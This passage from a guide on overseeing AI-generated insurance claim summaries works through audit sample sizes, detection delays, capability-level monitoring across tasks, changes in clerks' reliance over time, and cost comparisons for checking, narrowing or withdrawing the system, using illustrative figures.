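| New policy wording or reference documents | Correct the agreed answers, then rerun the cases concerned |
| New kind of claim or document | Test a random sample of those cases before delegating them |
| Audit alarm or one severe error | Audit a larger sample immediately and pause similar cases |
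| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Test the reviewers and the system together |
| A year since the last full test | Run a full test on fresh cases |

A replacement model starts without a track record. Even if the old model produced 352 clean summaries, enough to justify dropping checks at the costs in the earlier example, the insurer can't count them toward the new model's total.

### How quickly an audit reveals a change

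Suppose the insurer has dealt with the scanned letters and 1% of its summaries are now defective. It audits 100 summaries a week and raises an alarm if four or more are defective. Even if the defect rate stays at 1%, the alarm will go off by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the error rate then rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm is about 35% a week, so the insurer would take just under three weeks on average to notice. About 21 of the roughly 690 claims it receives each week would get a defective summary. By the time of the alarm, there would be 59 defective summaries, and the auditors would have read only eight or nine of them.

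A larger sample shortens the delay. In this table, the alarm level changes with the sample size to keep false alarms near or below 2% of weeks.

| Audited per week | Alarm at | Chance of alarm per week at 3% | Average delay | Defective summaries by then | Audit hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 defects | 19% | 5.3 weeks | 110 | 17 |
| 100 | 4 | 35% | 2.8 weeks | 59 | 33 |
| 200 | 6 | 56% | 1.8 weeks | 37 | 67 |
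| 400 | 9 | 85% | 1.2 weeks | 24 | 133 |

Going from 100 audits a week to 200 raises the alarm about a week sooner, which prevents about 14 extra defects. If each takes ten hours to fix, that saves 144 hours per incident. But the extra auditing takes 144 hours every month, so it is worthwhile only if the error rate jumps like this about once a month. The first 100 audits save far more time, because without them the fault might last six months, as the missing letters did, and waste some 3,600 hours. It makes sense to audit 200 or 400 a week for a short time after a change and then go back to 100.

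A small rise in the error rate can do more damage than a large one because it takes longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 2%, the weekly chance of an alarm is 14%, and the insurer takes seven weeks to notice, after 98 defective summaries. If the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm is almost certain in the first week, after about 69 defective summaries.

All this assumes that auditors find every defect in the files they read. If they catch only 45%, as the insurer's reviewers did in the earlier example, an error rate of 3% sets off the alarm in fewer than 5% of weeks, and the average delay grows to about five months. The insurer should therefore test its auditors with planted errors too.

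After an alarm, a second sample of 100 is a poor way to check whether the first result was a fluke, because a system with a 3% error rate would pass 65% of the time. Auditing a sample of 400 instead would give an 85% chance of confirming the problem.

### Monitoring one model across many tasks

A hospital or insurer may use the same model for dozens of tasks, too many to audit each one this thoroughly. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the model by capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting data, and combining the results from all the tasks that depend on each capability.

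They start from a difference between older medical AI and language models. Developers trained an older model for one task on records from one group of patients, so they expected it to get worse as patients changed. Nobody trained a language model for a particular hospital's discharge notes, so we have no reason to assume the same steady decline. Its performance depends more on instructions, out-of-date knowledge and how people use it, and a weakness in one task may well appear in others.

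Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the reports of omissions from all three tasks, they find that the omissions happen when the input is over a certain length. Shortening the input solves the problem in all three.

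They suggest having other AI models screen the output frequently and having people review what those models flag. The hospital would also store example inputs from every task, so staff could check whether a fault affects other tasks and whether a repair works for all of them. The screening models would need testing against human judgement, and the riskiest uses would keep their own monitoring.

This proposal has not been tested in a trial, and simple arithmetic suggests that it would help detection only modestly. Suppose the insurer uses one model for three tasks and audits 100 outputs a week from each. If all three error rates rise from 1% to 2%, at least one of the three separate alarms goes off in 37% of weeks, and a combined alarm set at eight defects in 300 goes off in 25%. If the rates stay at 1%, the separate alarms produce a false alarm in about 5% of weeks and the combined alarm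 in only about 1%. If just one task gets worse and its error rate rises to 3%, that task's own alarm goes off in 35% of weeks and the combined alarm in only about 13%. Combining the reports is probably more useful for working out what the errors have in common, which the insurer can do while keeping the separate alarms.

### How people's reliance changes over time

An audit of the system's output won't reveal that clerks have stopped opening files. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects. With made-up figures for the insurer, all from the same week, these would be:

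| Effect | Comparison | Correct decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Clerks using summaries for the first time, against clerks who have never had them | 98% and 96% | +2 points |
| Habituation | Clerks with six months' use, against first-time users | 95% and 98% | −3 points |
| Global | Clerks with six months' use, against clerks who have never had them | 95% and 96% | −1 point |
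| Skilling | Clerks who have just lost the summaries, against clerks who have never had them | 94% and 96% | −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-day pilot would make the summaries look helpful, even though they lead to worse decisions after six months. Separating the two effects also helps the insurer decide what to fix. The summaries help people who still check them, so the insurer should work on the checking before it looks for a better model. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, clerks would need more training before they started.

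To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop using it at different times. Dividing people into just two groups can measure the global effect with fewer participants, but it can't separate the other three. Showing the tool on randomly chosen cases gives biased results if using it also changes people's unaided work, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. Their method assumes that the system gives a single recommendation per case and stays the same during the trial. Many generative systems don't meet these assumptions, though they can have the same effects.

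The insurer doesn't have enough clerks to measure differences of one or two points this way. It can still introduce the summaries to randomly chosen groups at different times and give every group the same kinds of planted error. If new users catch 45 out of 100 and those with six months' experience catch 30, the difference is probably not due to chance.

Some warning signs are easy to collect, such as how often clerks open the file, correct a summary or pass it to a colleague. A drop in corrections is ambiguous on its own, but the weekly audit helps explain it. If auditors still find defects in 1% of summaries but clerks correct half as many as before, the clerks are probably checking less.

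### Checking more, narrowing the use or withdrawing

When an error rate rises right after a change, the first thing to try is undoing the change. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it still had that version. Customers can do this only while the supplier still offers the earlier version, so they need to know when it will be retired.

If undoing the change isn't possible, the insurer can compare its options in hours. Suppose that 3% of its summaries are now defective, and that the trouble is mostly in the 300 claims a month with scanned documents, where 21% are defective, against 1% of the other 2,700. With the example costs from the discussion of acceptable error rates, a month looks like this:

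| Choice | Reading time saved | Time lost to checks, repairs and escaped errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without checking | 500 hours | 900 hours | −400 hours |
| Check every summary for 6.3 minutes | 500 | 581 | −81 |
| Have clerks read the 300 scanned files, and check the other summaries for 50 seconds | 450 | 267 | +183 |
| Withdraw the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing the system is better here than checking more summaries, although more checking is the most natural response. At these costs, checking every summary stops being worthwhile once the error rate passes about 2.2%. Narrowing the use works because the errors are concentrated in files that an ordinary program can pick out. If they were scattered evenly, the insurer would have to withdraw the system until someone fixed it. The comparison again assumes that clerks who read full files make no mistakes.

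It also leaves out the audit, which at 100 files a week would reduce the gain from narrower use to about 39 hours. The sample needed to detect a given rise hardly depends on the number of claims, so an insurer with ten times the volume would need an audit of about the same size, and it would use up a much smaller share of the hours saved. A small firm may find that monitoring the system properly takes more time than delegation saves, which is a reasonable ground for not delegating the task.

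Severe errors need a different rule. If the system invents a reason for refusing a cancer claim, the insurer should stop using it for such claims that day, without waiting for three more defects. The insurer can usually keep using the system for ordinary summaries while it audits the larger sample, because a week's shutdown over a false alarm would lose about 115 hours of saved time.

The insurer also has to deal with the summaries that clerks have already used. In the three weeks before an average alarm, it would have settled nearly 2,000 claims, and rereading them all would take about 650 hours. It could start with the refusals, which affect the customers most likely to have lost money. If one claim in ten is refused, rereading those 200 or so files would take about 65 hours.

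Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will diagnose a fault, who must be told about it and how the work will continue if the model goes offline. The insurer can test this backup plan by switching the summaries off for a day and counting how many claims the clerks settle without them.
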